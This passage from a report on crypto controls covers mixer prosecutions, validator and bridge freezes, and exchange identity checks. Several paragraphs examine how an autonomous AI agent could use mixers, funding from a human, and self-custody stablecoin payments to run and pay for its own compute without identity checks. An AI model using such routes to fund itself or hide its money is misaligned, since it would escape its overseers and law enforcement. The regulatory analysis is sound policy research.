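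Pertsev argued that he had built a privacy tool, that users were responsible for what they did with it, and that its design made it impossible for him to stop them. The judges held the design against him, reasoning that the mixer worked as he and his co-founders had intended and that he should have built in a way to act against abuse if he wanted one. They also found that Tornado Cash was more than a tool for its users because it carried out the concealment itself.

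As evidence of what Pertsev knew, the court relied on chat groups he had taken part in, where members discussed thefts and stolen ether going into the mixer. He kept improving the mixer until his arrest. Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison* quotes a translation of the ruling, in which the court found that he "consciously accepted the significant chance" that criminal ether was coming in. The court didn't require proof that he knew about each deposit.

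Some Dutch lawyers think the judgment is too vague about what Pertsev knew. A comment in Bijzonderstrafrecht.nl's *Kritiek op vonnis in de Tornado Cash-zaak* argues that it doesn't properly settle what he knew, how specific that knowledge had to be, or whether he had it when he committed the acts for which the court convicted him. The timing matters because he and the other developers gave up control of the pools in 2020. After that, he couldn't change the pools whatever he learned, but he could still stop promoting the mixer or working on the parts around it.

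His appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, goes further. The DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026) describes a panel where she asked whether somebody should be responsible "in eternity" for what others do with code that nobody can change. She compared the case to prosecuting a carmaker because robbers used one of its cars to get away. The comparison fits a developer who publishes a program and then has nothing more to do with it, but it is weaker when the developer hears about the crimes while still working on the program.

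The Dutch ruling and the American appeals court's ruling in *Van Loon* are compatible because the courts answered different questions. *Van Loon* held that nobody owns the pools now, while the Dutch judges asked who had made them and with what knowledge. But the rulings give developers opposite incentives, since giving up control of a mixer protects it from sanctions under *Van Loon* but helps to convict its developer in the Netherlands.

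The Dutch authorities released Pertsev from detention in early 2025 so that he could prepare his appeal. By mid-2026 the appeal court in 's-Hertogenbosch had not set a hearing date, and the panel's moderator hoped for a hearing in 2027. This account comes from the DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for developers of decentralised finance.

### Roman Storm

Storm, an American citizen, stood trial in New York in July 2025 on three conspiracy charges. On 6 August the jury reached a verdict on one of them:

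| Charge (conspiracy to ...) | Verdict |
|---|---|
| operate an unlicensed money transmitting business | Guilty |
| launder money | No unanimous verdict |
| violate sanctions against North Korea | No unanimous verdict |

The first charge falls under section 1960 of the federal criminal code, which defines an "unlicensed" money transmitting business in three ways. Clause (A) covers a business that moves money without a required state licence, and clause (B) covers one that has not registered with the Treasury. Clause (C) covers a business that moves money it knows comes from crime, even if it is licensed and registered. According to DL News, prosecutors argued at Storm's trial that he knew he was handling money from crime.

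Storm's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the founders never held anyone's coins. Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused in September 2024. She read the statute as not requiring a money transmitter to control the money. Under that reading, a developer can't escape the charge simply by designing a mixer in which users keep their own notes. Prosecutors still have to show that Storm ran a business and didn't merely write a program, so the website and the relayer system mattered to their case.

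The jury deadlocked on the other two charges rather than acquitting Storm, so prosecutors were free to try him on them again. The conviction carries a maximum sentence of five years. A convicted defendant can ask the trial judge to set the verdict aside and, if that fails, appeal after sentencing. If an appeals court disagreed with Failla about control, prosecutors would lose much of their basis for charging developers in the same way.

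### The Samourai Wallet founders

Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill ran Samourai, a Bitcoin wallet app with two services for hiding where money came from. Whirlpool coordinated exchanges of bitcoin between groups of users, and Ricochet added extra transfers between a sender and a recipient. More than 80,000 bitcoin, worth over $2 billion at the time, passed through the two services, and the founders earned more than $6 million in fees.

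On 30 July 2025 both men pleaded guilty to conspiring to operate a money transmitting business that they knew transmitted criminal proceeds (IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service plead guilty* (2025)). In November Judge Denise Cote sentenced Rodriguez to five years, the maximum, and Hill to four. They also paid fines of $250,000 each and forfeited about $6.4 million in fees. According to IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025), they had moved over $237 million in criminal proceeds. That is at most 12% of what went through the two services, so most of the money Samourai handled was either lawful or not traceable to a crime.

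The evidence of knowledge was much stronger against Rodriguez and Hill than against Pertsev. Rodriguez described mixing in a WhatsApp message as "money laundering for bitcoin". Hill recommended Whirlpool on a darknet forum to somebody who wanted to "clean dirty BTC". In July 2020, after hackers broke into a large social media platform, Rodriguez publicly encouraged them to send the proceeds through Whirlpool, and both founders expressed disappointment when the hackers chose a competitor.

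Samourai's users kept their own private keys, as Tornado Cash's users keep their notes. But Samourai's mixer, Whirlpool, needed a server to organise each round, and the founders ran it, whereas the Tornado Cash pools have no comparable server. The Record reported that American authorities seized Samourai's domain and servers in April 2024 with help from Iceland.

### What the Justice Department says it will charge

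The Justice Department changed its policy between Storm's indictment and his trial. In an April 2025 memo, it promised to stop pursuing mixers "for the acts of their end users or unwitting violations of regulations", DL News reported. A footnote still allowed cases against owners who know that the money comes from crime. Prosecutors said Storm was one of them, so his trial went ahead.

Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, announced that "merely writing code without ill intent is not a crime" (The Block's *Writing code without ill intent is not a crime* (2025)). He said that under clauses (A) and (B) of section 1960, prosecutors now need evidence that a defendant knew about the specific legal requirement and wilfully broke it. Under clause (C), the department won't approve new charges if the software is "truly decentralized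 and solely automates peer-to-peer transactions" and no third party has custody and control of users' assets, according to MEXC's *U.S. Justice Department Official Says Writing Code Without Bad Intent*.

The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) connects the second limit to 2019 guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury's money laundering bureau. Many developers had relied on that guidance. It doesn't bind the Justice Department, but Galeotti said prosecutors should consider it. WilmerHale's *DOJ Signals Approach to Digital Assets* (2025) puts more emphasis on the prosecutions he left open, including clause (C) cases involving knowledge of criminal proceeds, and charges of fraud and money laundering.

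It is hard to say whether Tornado Cash would pass Galeotti's test. Nobody has custody of the ether in the pools, which counts in its favour. But the founders had built a relayer register that brought in money, and a prosecutor could argue that the system did more than "solely" automate transfers. A writer in Bitcoin Magazine believes the department would still prosecute both Storm and the Samourai founders. He is probably right about Samourai, given the server and the messages to hackers. Cote sentenced the two Samourai founders about three months after the speech.

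A later administration could also easily reverse the policy, which doesn't bind courts or affect the money laundering and sanctions charges. Supporters of developers therefore want a statute. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act would prevent the government from treating developers as money transmitters if they don't control their users' money. The House included a version of it in the CLARITY Act, the crypto bill that the Senate declined to take up in September 2026.

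People who want such protection point to users with good reasons to hide. Bota Jardemalie, a lawyer who received political asylum after Kazakhstan pursued her, said at the Dutch panel that activists depend on privacy technology because authoritarian governments use financial rules against them. But Nicolas Roos, the federal prosecutor who announced the Samourai sentences, said that laundering services make it virtually impossible for victims to recover stolen money.

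Both are right about the people they have in mind, and a rule based on conduct could serve most of them. Samourai's founders solicited stolen money, and prosecuting them for it doesn't threaten somebody who publishes privacy software for activists. Pertsev's conviction threatens that person more, because it rests on his carrying on when he knew that criminals were among the users, and almost any developer of a popular mixer will know that.

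### When nobody is left to charge

Prosecution works best against a mixer that cannot run without its operator. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran Bitcoin Fog, an older mixer of this kind. The court found the evidence linking him to the mixer reliable enough (Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*). The dispute was over who operated the service, since no one doubted that it had an operator.

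Tornado Cash's ether pools kept working after Pertsev's arrest and Storm's conviction, and would keep working if every founder were in prison. A long prison sentence can discourage other developers from writing such a mixer, or from putting their names to it, but it has no effect on one that already exists. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that future mixers could refuse deposits from addresses that tracing companies have flagged, but nobody can add such a check to the existing pools.

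The remaining targets are the people who use the pools or make them easier to use. A government can charge a thief who deposits stolen ether, if it can identify the thief, and it can go after whoever hosts a copy of the website or runs a relayer. It can also scare users away, which seems to have happened to most of them in 2022. An AI agent acting without a person behind it would be harder to scare. The agent could call the contract directly, wait as long as it liked and pay its own fee if the new address had some ether. But anyone could still see that its coins came from a mixer, and an exchange could refuse them.

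## Blocking by validators, bridges and whole chains

No issuer can freeze a native coin, but a chain's operators can refuse payments from an address. On Ethereum, such refusals delayed a typical Tornado Cash transaction by less than a minute, even when they were most common. On some smaller chains, validators or a committee have frozen coins, and twice in 2026 a committee moved ether out of a thief's address without its private key.

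### How long a refusal delays a payment

A few firms assemble most of Ethereum's blocks. In a sample of block auctions in *Becoming Immutable* (2025), Beaverbuild submitted 40% of candidate blocks, Titan 26% and Rsync 15%. These are shares of bids rather than of winning blocks, but they suggest that three firms could keep a payment out of a large share of blocks.

If the producers of a share c of blocks refuse a payment, each new block includes it with probability 1 − c, so the payment waits 1/(1 − c) blocks on average. When c is 70%, the wait is about 3.3 blocks, or 40 seconds.

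| Share refusing | Average wait in blocks | Average wait in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12 seconds |
| 50% | 2 | 24 seconds |
| 70% | 3.3 | 40 seconds |
| 90% | 10 | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 100 | 20 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The calculation assumes that the payment offers a competitive fee and that each block's producer is chosen independently of the last. Even if 80% of block producers refused such payments, only about 1% of the payments would wait longer than four minutes.

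Validators are unlikely to refuse a payment almost unanimously, because whoever accepts it collects the fee and can sometimes earn far more. The Binance thieves hurriedly sold stablecoins for ether at bad prices, and block builders and validators made $29.5 million from those trades, according to a Bitquery analysis that Novaknown cites.

A simple majority of validators could stop a payment if they also rejected other validators' blocks that contained it, because the chain follows the branch with the most validator votes. Martin Köppelmann, co-founder of the blockchain company Gnosis, warned in October 2022 that if the filtering validators stopped voting for blocks with sanctioned transactions, they would eventually form a "100% censoring chain" (Haig, *More Than Half of Ethereum Network is Excluding U.S.-Sanctioned Wallets*). The validators never did this. The delays in the table therefore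 apply only while operators who refuse a payment still accept blocks that contain it.

### Filtering after the Tornado Cash listing

After OFAC listed Tornado Cash in August 2022, many relays and builders began excluding transactions with the listed addresses. The share of blocks from relays with such a policy, tracked by the website MEV Watch, passed half by mid-October and peaked at 79% on 22 November, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum’s OFAC-Compliant blocks drop to 47%*. At that level, a transaction with a listed address would wait an average of 57 seconds to enter a block, instead of 12.

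The share of OFAC-compliant Ethereum blocks then fell to 47% in 2023, and The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* later reported a further drop to 27%. Nobody had ordered validators to use the filtering relays, and many switched to relays that didn't filter. Köppelmann welcomed the drop but pointed out that only three relays supplied 47% of the uncensored block space.

A count based on relay policies can overstate or understate filtering. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that every relay that promised to follow the sanctions let some forbidden transactions through, though far fewer than other relays did. But a builder can also drop a transaction before the block reaches a neutral relay, and four of the five biggest builders were doing so in December 2023, according to CoinDesk's *Ethereum's 'Censorship' Problem Is Getting Worse* (2023). The fall to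 27% therefore overstates how much the filtering had eased.

All these figures predate March 2025, when OFAC delisted the mixer and removed the main legal reason for the filtering. There seem to be no comparable measurements since then, so it isn't clear how many blocks still exclude the other Ethereum addresses on OFAC's list.

Bitcoin miners seem to have filtered much less. In *Fifteen OFAC-sanctioned transactions missing from blocks*, b10c (2025) looked for payments that mining pools could have included but didn't, and found fifteen from sanctioned addresses over a few weeks. b10c suspected one pool, F2Pool, of filtering, and noted that the payments went through anyway. If a pool with a tenth of the mining power refuses a payment, the average wait rises from 10 minutes to about 11.

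### A rule to force payments in

Ethereum's developers plan to make filtering harder with a change named FOCIL. It is the main feature of Hegotá, the upgrade due after Glamsterdam. The Ethereum project's *Hegotá* page gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected date but doesn't confirm it. The first test network had a target date of 31 August 2026, according to its *focil-devnet-0 spec*.

Thiery, d'Amato and colleagues, in *EIP-7805*, describe how it works:

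1. For each block, the protocol picks a committee of validators (16 of them on the test network).
2. Each member lists pending transactions it has seen and publishes the list.
3. The builder of the next block has to include the listed transactions.
4. Other validators vote only for a block that respects the lists.

One willing committee member is enough to get a payment listed. If 80% of validators refused to list it, the chance that all 16 members would refuse is 0.8^16, or about 3%. The payment would have about a 97% chance of being listed on the first attempt, compared with a 20% chance today of getting a builder willing to take it.

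The *Hegotá Headliner Proposal* says that any valid transaction will get into a block "within a bounded timeframe". That depends on most validators enforcing FOCIL's inclusion lists, so FOCIL does not protect against the hostile majority that Köppelmann described.

### Sui and the Cetus theft

Blocking a payment takes much less agreement among validators on Sui, a younger chain, than on Ethereum. Validators with two-thirds of Sui's stake (the coins put up as deposits) have to approve each transaction, so validators with a little over one-third can stop it. If validators with one-third of the stake on Ethereum refused a payment, they would delay it by six seconds.

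On 22 May 2025, an attacker took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on the Sui blockchain. Without holding a vote first, Sui's validators refused to process transactions from two of the attacker's addresses, which held $162 million, or 73% of the stolen funds. The freeze did not stop the other $61 million.

Cetus then asked for a vote on getting the money back. The Sui Foundation organised the vote and proposed an upgrade that would let a chosen address send one predetermined transaction from each of the attacker's addresses. Votes were weighted by stake, and coin holders could move their stake to a validator they agreed with. Voting opened on 27 May and ended two days later with 90.9% of the stake in favour. The money went to a wallet with six keys, any four of which could release it. Cetus, the foundation and the security firm OtterSec held two each.

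The Foundation kept its own stake out of the vote to stay neutral, but it was also arranging to lend Cetus money and held a third of the keys. In *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, Jakobson compares the vote with Ethereum's response to the 2016 theft from an investment fund named The DAO. Most of Ethereum's users changed the chain's rules to undo that theft. Others objected that if people can rewrite a ledger for a good cause, they can also rewrite it for a bad one, and they carried on with the old chain as Ethereum Classic.

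In October 2022, BNB Chain's validators stopped the whole network during a $570 million bridge theft, which held up everyone's payments. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) reports that only approved builders can bid for blocks on that chain. It found them dropping transactions that pay too little, but the same small group would also be an obvious place to apply sanctions.

Having a well-known company behind a chain doesn't guarantee that anyone can freeze the chain's native coin. Ripple is closely associated with one such coin, XRP. After the Binance theft, the company froze its dollar token, RLUSD, but could do nothing about the 233 million XRP that the thieves had taken in the first four minutes.

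### Ether on Arbitrum

Ether can also be held on a layer-2 network, which processes transactions more cheaply and records the results on Ethereum. On Arbitrum, one such network, any nine of the 12 Security Council members can change the core contracts immediately.

On 18 April 2026, thieves took $292 million from KelpDAO, a crypto staking service. Two days later the council removed 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, from one of their addresses on Arbitrum (The Block, *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*). Law enforcement had supplied information about the thieves' identity, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*.

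Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how the council did this in a single Ethereum transaction. The council replaced the contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum with a version that could imitate any sender. It then sent an order that appeared to come from the thief, moving the ether to an address that only a vote of Arbitrum's token holders can unlock. Finally, it restored the original contract.

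Most replies on Arbitrum's forum approved of the rescue, but several expressed unease about the power it used. Robby Greenfield wrote that the ability to impersonate an address could be used for more than recovering stolen money. Another participant noted that the council had published no criteria and asked what would stop it from using the power "under less clear circumstances". These complaints are fair, because the holder has already lost the ether before the vote on who gets it.

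The council recovered the $30 million from the Binance theft in the same way on 30 October, about four hours after the theft began. The money was 8,425 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) reports that the forced transfers also cancelled any payments the thief had already signed with the same sequence numbers for that address.

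Most other layer-2 networks also have this power, though Arbitrum is unusual in having used it. The tracking site L2BEAT found that 79 of 83 layer-2 networks can change their rules without giving users time to withdraw (Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds*, 2026). Each network's controllers would still have to write and agree to such a change, but ether on most of these networks is much easier to seize than ether on Ethereum.

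The KelpDAO thieves converted the rest of their money to bitcoin through THORChain, a network for exchanging native coins between chains. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* reports that no THORChain operator was willing to freeze or reject the transfers.

### Closing a bridge

A bridge can refuse to exchange its copies of a coin for the originals. In November 2025, an attacker exploited Balancer, a trading protocol that runs on several chains. The board that governs Gnosis Chain's bridge halted withdrawals of major tokens, including USDC and wrapped ether, to keep the stolen ones from leaving the chain. The halt also delayed withdrawals for every other holder of those tokens.

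The halt kept the money on a small chain whose validators could intervene. They first blocked the stolen funds, and in December they adopted new rules that recovered $9.4 million without the approval of whoever held the private key. The process took about 30 days. Köppelmann, who had called the filtering on Ethereum a "sad milestone in censorship", runs a company associated with the chain that made this recovery.

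Tokens that stand for ether can be easier to recover than ether itself. After the same theft, a group of seven keyholders at StakeWise, a staking service, destroyed the service's tokens in the attacker's wallet and created new ones elsewhere, recovering $20.7 million. StakeWise then started a vote on giving up the power to do this.

### How often operators step in

In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) collected 705 thefts and failures from 2016 to 2026. They judged that somebody could in theory have intervened in 601 of them, and found that somebody did in 130. Those 130 cases accounted for $7.5 billion of the $9.6 billion lost in the 601, so operators mostly act when the sums are large.

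They classify each intervention by how much it affects and by who can order it. The first scale runs from a whole network through one asset, one application and one feature of an application down to a single account. The second has three levels, which they compared in 52 cases with verified details:

| Who decides | Cases | Typical time to contain the theft | Average containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
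| A fixed set of keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| A council with delegated powers | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A vote or community-wide agreement | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The order of the times is plausible, but the success rates don't show that votes work best against theft, because in both the Sui and Gnosis cases validators had blocked the money before anyone voted on recovering it. Elem and Talmon make the same point and warn that the group of five is small and mixed.

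Their more useful finding is that blocking an account or a single feature worked about as well as stopping a whole application or chain, with an average success of 43.5% against 40.4%. But narrow freezes can have gaps. The Sonic network froze a Balancer attacker's addresses within two hours, but 78.5% of the money still escaped because the attacker had signed permission for an unfrozen address to collect it.

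### Which native coins are out of reach

Freezing some coins would take cooperation that nobody has managed to organise, while for others a small group has the power to freeze, or could easily add it, and has chosen not to use it. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains by the exchange Bybit, which found working freeze functions in 16 and another 19 that could add one with fairly minor changes. VeChain disputed its inclusion because its blocklist came from a community vote rather than a company's key. That difference affects whether a freeze is legitimate, but the holder can't spend the coins in either case.

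| Coin | Who would have to act | Record | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | Most of the mining power | One pool may have filtered; others took the payments | Out of reach in practice |
| Ether on Ethereum | Most validators, or most users changing the rules | Short delays in 2022; one rule change, in 2016 | Out of reach in practice |
| Ether on Arbitrum | Nine council members | Taken from thieves twice in 2026 | Within reach |
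| Ether on most other layer-2 networks | Whoever controls upgrades | Varies | Mostly protected by custom |
| Sui's coin | Validators with over a third of the stake | Two addresses blocked in 2025 | Within reach |
| Coins on the 19 chains that could add a freeze | Developers and validators | No freeze function yet | Protected only by custom |

The Binance case supports the first row, because miners were still processing payments from anyone with a valid key a month after the largest crypto theft on record. EconoTimes' *Binance Seeks Global Freeze Order for 23,444 Addresses Holding 21,543 Bitcoin (BTC)* reported on 1 December 2026 that the exchange wanted a worldwide court order to freeze the coins. The thieves held 18,270 bitcoin at first, so the higher figure suggests they have since bought more with other stolen money.

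Small balances are less likely to be frozen than the table suggests, even on chains that can freeze funds. In December 2025, Flow's validators halted the network in response to a theft of about $3.9 million, then restricted 1,060 accounts. That was the smallest theft to prompt any of the chain-wide responses described here, and few validators would stop a network or call a vote over an address holding a few hundred dollars.

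## Identity checks where money enters and leaves crypto

Nobody can freeze bitcoin in its owner's own wallet, but an exchange can freeze bitcoin that the owner deposits with it. An exchange also knows which customer withdrew coins to which address, so it can often put a name to an otherwise anonymous wallet. Both powers depend on the money going through a firm that has to check identities. An AI agent that earns crypto and spends it as crypto may never deal with such a firm.

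### What an exchange does

When somebody opens an account, the exchange runs a KYC check. It asks for details such as a name, an address and an identity document, verifies them against a reliable source and screens the customer against sanctions lists. If the customer is a company, the exchange also has to find out who owns or controls it. In the EU, crypto firms must then monitor transactions, report suspicious ones and apply extra controls to transfers involving self-custody wallets, according to Transparency International EU (2026).

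Suppose a customer named Anna wants to withdraw 2,000 USDC from an EU exchange to a wallet of her own. The exchange takes four steps:

1. It compares the address with sanctions lists and with labels from tracing companies, which mark addresses they have linked to thefts, scams or mixers.
2. It records Anna's details and the recipient's name and address. Here the recipient is also Anna.
3. Because the amount is above €1,000, it assesses whether she owns or controls the address. A common test is to ask for a message signed with the address's private key.
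4. It pays her from a pooled wallet that it uses for many customers.

The second and third steps come from the European Union's 2023 regulation on transfers of funds and crypto, which has applied since 30 December 2024. If Anna were paying a customer of another exchange, a duty called the travel rule would require her exchange to send the details to the other one before or with the payment. The details can go through a separate channel, which keeps them off the public ledger.

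An exchange can't block a deposit on the blockchain. The coins arrive at an address whose key the exchange holds, and it then decides whether to credit them to the customer. If information about the sender is missing, the exchange must reject or return the payment, or ask for the information before the customer can use the coins. It may also freeze the account and report to the country's financial intelligence unit, the government office that collects reports of suspicious transactions.

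Each exchange verifies only its own customer, so the EU rules work best when there is an exchange at both ends:

| Payment | Sender's details | Recipient's details |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange to exchange | The sending exchange verifies them | The receiving exchange verifies them |
| Exchange to self-custody wallet | The exchange verifies them | The exchange records them; above €1,000 it also assesses whether its customer owns the wallet |
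| Self-custody wallet to exchange | The exchange records them; above €1,000 it also assesses whether its customer owns the wallet | The exchange verifies them |
| Self-custody wallet to self-custody wallet | Nobody collects them | Nobody collects them |

For riskier transfers in the middle two rows, the exchange may also have to verify the other party, ask where the coins came from or watch the account more closely.

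The accuracy of address screening depends on the labels it uses. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) says that tracing companies classify addresses differently, which makes their results hard to compare. An exchange that relied on the labels in Bitquery's data would have found nothing against about 95% of the addresses that Tether still has frozen.

Exchanges also look at how customers behave. FATF describes an Indian exchange that noticed a group of customers who deposited USDT, sold it at once, withdrew the rupees and did nothing else. Their internet connections led to South-East Asia, and several of them had logged in from the same device. Investigators found that 241 of the users' locations were in and around Cambodian scam compounds, and the Indian authorities blocked the payment company handling the workers' wages. FATF's title for the case refers to "trafficked humans", so the exchange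 had probably found some of the scam industry's victims rather than the people running it.

An honest AI agent could easily trigger the same warnings. One of FATF's warning signs is a series of payments from apparently unrelated people to a single address, which is what an agent selling small services to strangers would receive. Someone would have to explain the payments to the exchange, most obviously the account holder.

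### How one withdrawal identifies a wallet

Anyone can see on the ledger that an exchange has paid a certain address, but not which customer asked for the payment, because it came from a pooled wallet. The exchange's records show the customer's name.

Say Anna's address later pays 500 USDC to a shop and 1,500 USDC to an address that police are investigating. The police trace the money back to Anna's address, and from there to the exchange, which can tell them who made the withdrawal. They can also see every other payment into and out of her address, and can now probably link those payments to her. If the same address appears on other Ethereum-compatible chains, it is probably hers there too, because those chains derive addresses from keys in the same way.

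A French case in FATF's report shows the strength and limits of this method. In early 2025, an exchange noticed that a customer was regularly sending small amounts of stablecoins to one outside wallet. Tracing software linked that wallet to sanctioned addresses used for terrorist financing. The exchange sent the customer's identity and the transaction details to France's financial intelligence unit. The exchange could name the sender with confidence, but it had only suspicions about who held the receiving wallet.

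The exchange's record shows who ordered a withdrawal, but that person may not hold the key to the receiving wallet. The link to the customer gets weaker with each further payment, because the next address may belong to a shop or a stranger. If Anna funds an AI agent's wallet, the record names Anna even if only the agent can spend the money. Police can then question her, but she may not be able to give the money back. If the agent later earns its own income, police can learn little from her withdrawal about who is paying it now.

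An exchange's record of a customer's identity can also be deleted while the transactions remain on the blockchain. The European Union's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation requires firms to keep customer records for five years after the business relationship ends and then generally delete the personal data, although authorities can order up to five more years of retention in particular cases. A long-running agent could therefore still be operating after the record of who first paid for it is deleted.

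### The rules in late 2026

Under FATF's standard, countries should license and supervise crypto firms and make them follow the travel rule. In its July 2026 count, FATF found that 91 of the 109 jurisdictions that answered its survey (83%) had passed travel rule laws, up from 73% a year earlier (FATF, 2026).

Enforcement is much further behind. Of those 91 jurisdictions, 55 had never issued a finding or directive or taken any other supervisory action on the travel rule. FATF's summary calls this "almost half", but it is 60%. So only 36 of the 109 jurisdictions had both a law and some record of applying it. Lack of enforcement in some countries weakens the rule even in those that enforce it, since an exchange can't receive customer details from a foreign firm that never collected them.

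The standard does not generally require identity checks by people who pay each other from self-custody wallets, or by companies that only supply the wallet software. But it does expect exchanges to collect both parties' details when a customer sends crypto to such a wallet. Some countries ask for more. According to FATF, the measures Singapore expects include limiting customers to transfers between their own accounts and wallets. Germany let one company issue a euro stablecoin on condition that it verify who owns a self-custody wallet before redeeming tokens to that wallet.

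The EU's 2023 regulation requires exchanges to collect names for crypto transfers of any size. If an AI agent had no person or company behind it, a customer paying it from an EU exchange account would have no legal name to enter for the recipient, and the exchange is not allowed to send the payment until it has the required information. The problem doesn't arise if the customer pays from a self-custody wallet.

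From 10 July 2027, the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will also ban crypto firms from keeping anonymous accounts, or accounts that let customers obscure transactions with "anonymity-enhancing coins". Mondaq calls this one of the biggest changes in the EU's package. Index.vn's *EU Targets Privacy Coins While Leaving Bitcoin Transfers Untouched* notes that the ban applies to firms, not holders. Someone in the EU who owns Zcash will still be able to keep and spend it, but not sell it through a regulated firm.

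The EU could restrict self-custody transfers further. The 2023 regulation requires the European Commission to report on their risks by 1 July 2026. In a second report, due by 30 June 2027, the Commission must consider stronger measures, including the "limitation, control or prohibition" of transfers involving self-custody wallets. A prohibition would stop exchanges from paying out to those wallets, but it would be very hard to enforce between two people who hold their own keys.

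**The United States.** American exchanges are money services businesses and must run anti-money-laundering programmes, but no special reporting rule covers their customers' payments to self-custody wallets. The Treasury's FinCEN bureau proposed one on 23 December 2020. FinCEN's *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2021) compares the proposed reports to those that banks already file on large cash transactions. Banks and exchanges would have had to report transactions above $10,000, and keep records of those above $3,000, if they involved self-custody wallets or wallets hosted by firms in certain countries that FinCEN identified.

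The crypto industry fought the proposal, which became known as the "midnight unhosted wallet rule", and the Treasury dropped it in 2024. Sources differ on the date. CryptoSlate (2026) gives 12 April, the date in the Treasury's list of completed actions. Unchained's *U.S. Treasury Withdraws Proposed Reporting Requirements for Unhosted Wallets* reports that the news came out with a Federal Register document of 16 August, and Troutman Pepper's *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets* gives 19 August.

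The withdrawal matters less for tracing than the fight over it might suggest, because investigators can still get a name by asking an American exchange, which knows its own customer and the address it paid. But they don't get an automatic report of every large payment, which might have told them whom to ask about.

The American travel rule was written for ordinary money transfers. FinCEN's *Threshold for the Requirement To Collect, Retain, and Transmit Information* (2020) proposed a new threshold for transfers that begin or end abroad, and a "clarification" of how the rule covers crypto. The word "clarification" suggests that FinCEN thought the rule already covered crypto.

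In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed overhauling anti-money-laundering programmes across the financial sector, including at money services businesses. The accounting firm BDO (2026) expects separate money laundering and sanctions rules for stablecoin issuers to take effect by 18 January 2027.

### Evidence that exchanges matter

The best evidence comes from Bitquery's study of frozen USDT addresses, which traced where their money came from. Most of the money started at a licensed exchange. Millions of addresses had sent money to the frozen ones, but on Tron a few dozen sources were linked to half the frozen addresses that ever received funds. Six of Binance's hot wallets each paid about 1,400 addresses that Tether later froze. Bybit, OKX, HTX, KuCoin and MEXC were each the source of hundreds of millions of dollars.

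This supports the idea that exchanges are a control point, because a few companies hold customer records connected to thousands of suspect addresses. But Bitquery doesn't give the exact share of the money that came from exchanges. Its list of large sources includes Huione, the Cambodian group accused of money laundering, so not every large source had serious identity checks.

Totals for individual exchanges can be misleading. One Kraken wallet appears to have sent $3.36 billion, more than any other, but 94% of that went to a single counterparty. Without that counterparty, the total is about $200 million.

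The links also don't show that the exchanges did anything wrong, as Bitquery stresses, since no exchange can know that Tether will freeze an address two years later. They don't show that the exchanges knew who the criminals were, either. If a fraud victim buys USDT at an exchange and sends it to a scammer, the ledger shows a payment from the exchange to an address that Tether later froze, but the exchange's records name the victim, not the scammer. Bitquery can't tell how many of the payments were like this.

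A comparison with a random sample of legitimate USDT addresses would help, because dollars mostly enter crypto through exchanges and those addresses might have much the same sources. Also, "half of all the funded addresses" is a count of addresses rather than dollars, so an address that received $20 from Binance and $2 million from elsewhere would count as linked to Binance.

Some of the money also goes back to exchanges. Among the funds that escaped from addresses Tether froze quickly, Bitquery traced at least $102 million to OKX on Ethereum, and $45 million to Binance and $24 million to HTX on Tron. All three figures are minimums, because Bitquery can recognise far more of some exchanges' deposit addresses than of others'. An exchange has more power when it receives coins than when it pays out, since it then has both the coins and the name of the person who wants to sell them.

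FATF describes a Canadian drug case in which the suspects bought ether at a regulated exchange, swapped it for stablecoins on services without KYC checks and moved the stablecoins through several wallets. They sold some through informal brokers and some through regulated exchanges. Despite the gap in identity checks, financial intelligence reports helped police trace the money and identify the network.

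### What an agent can buy without converting crypto

An exchange can check people who convert crypto, but not people who only hold it. If a customer pays an agent in USDC and the agent pays its suppliers in USDC, all from self-custody wallets, none of them has to pass an identity check. According to FATF, 58 of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of direct payments between self-custody wallets called it high, but only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collect data on such payments.

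Marino and Juels define on-ramps and off-ramps broadly enough to include places where people trade crypto for goods and services. Governments have much less control over these places than over exchanges. FATF's standard covers businesses that exchange, transfer or look after crypto for other people, and a company that accepts USDC for its own products doesn't obviously do any of these. Marino and Juels also acknowledge that the growth of stablecoins may reduce the need for exchanges as off-ramps.

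Some buyers already spend large sums in stablecoins without converting them to ordinary currency. FATF cites an assessment that North Korean organisations have used USDT in deals for military equipment and for raw materials such as copper for munitions. It adds that data on the wider use of stablecoins to buy goods and services "remains limited".

An AI agent's main expenses are computing power and, if it doesn't run its own model, access to one. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how an agent could pay for itself indefinitely. In the paper's analysis, expected revenue has to cover the costs of running the model, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. The agent needs an off-ramp only for the costs it can't pay in crypto.

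They find crypto sellers for most of the list:

- **Model access.** OpenRouter and AI/ML API, two services that sell access to many models, accept crypto.
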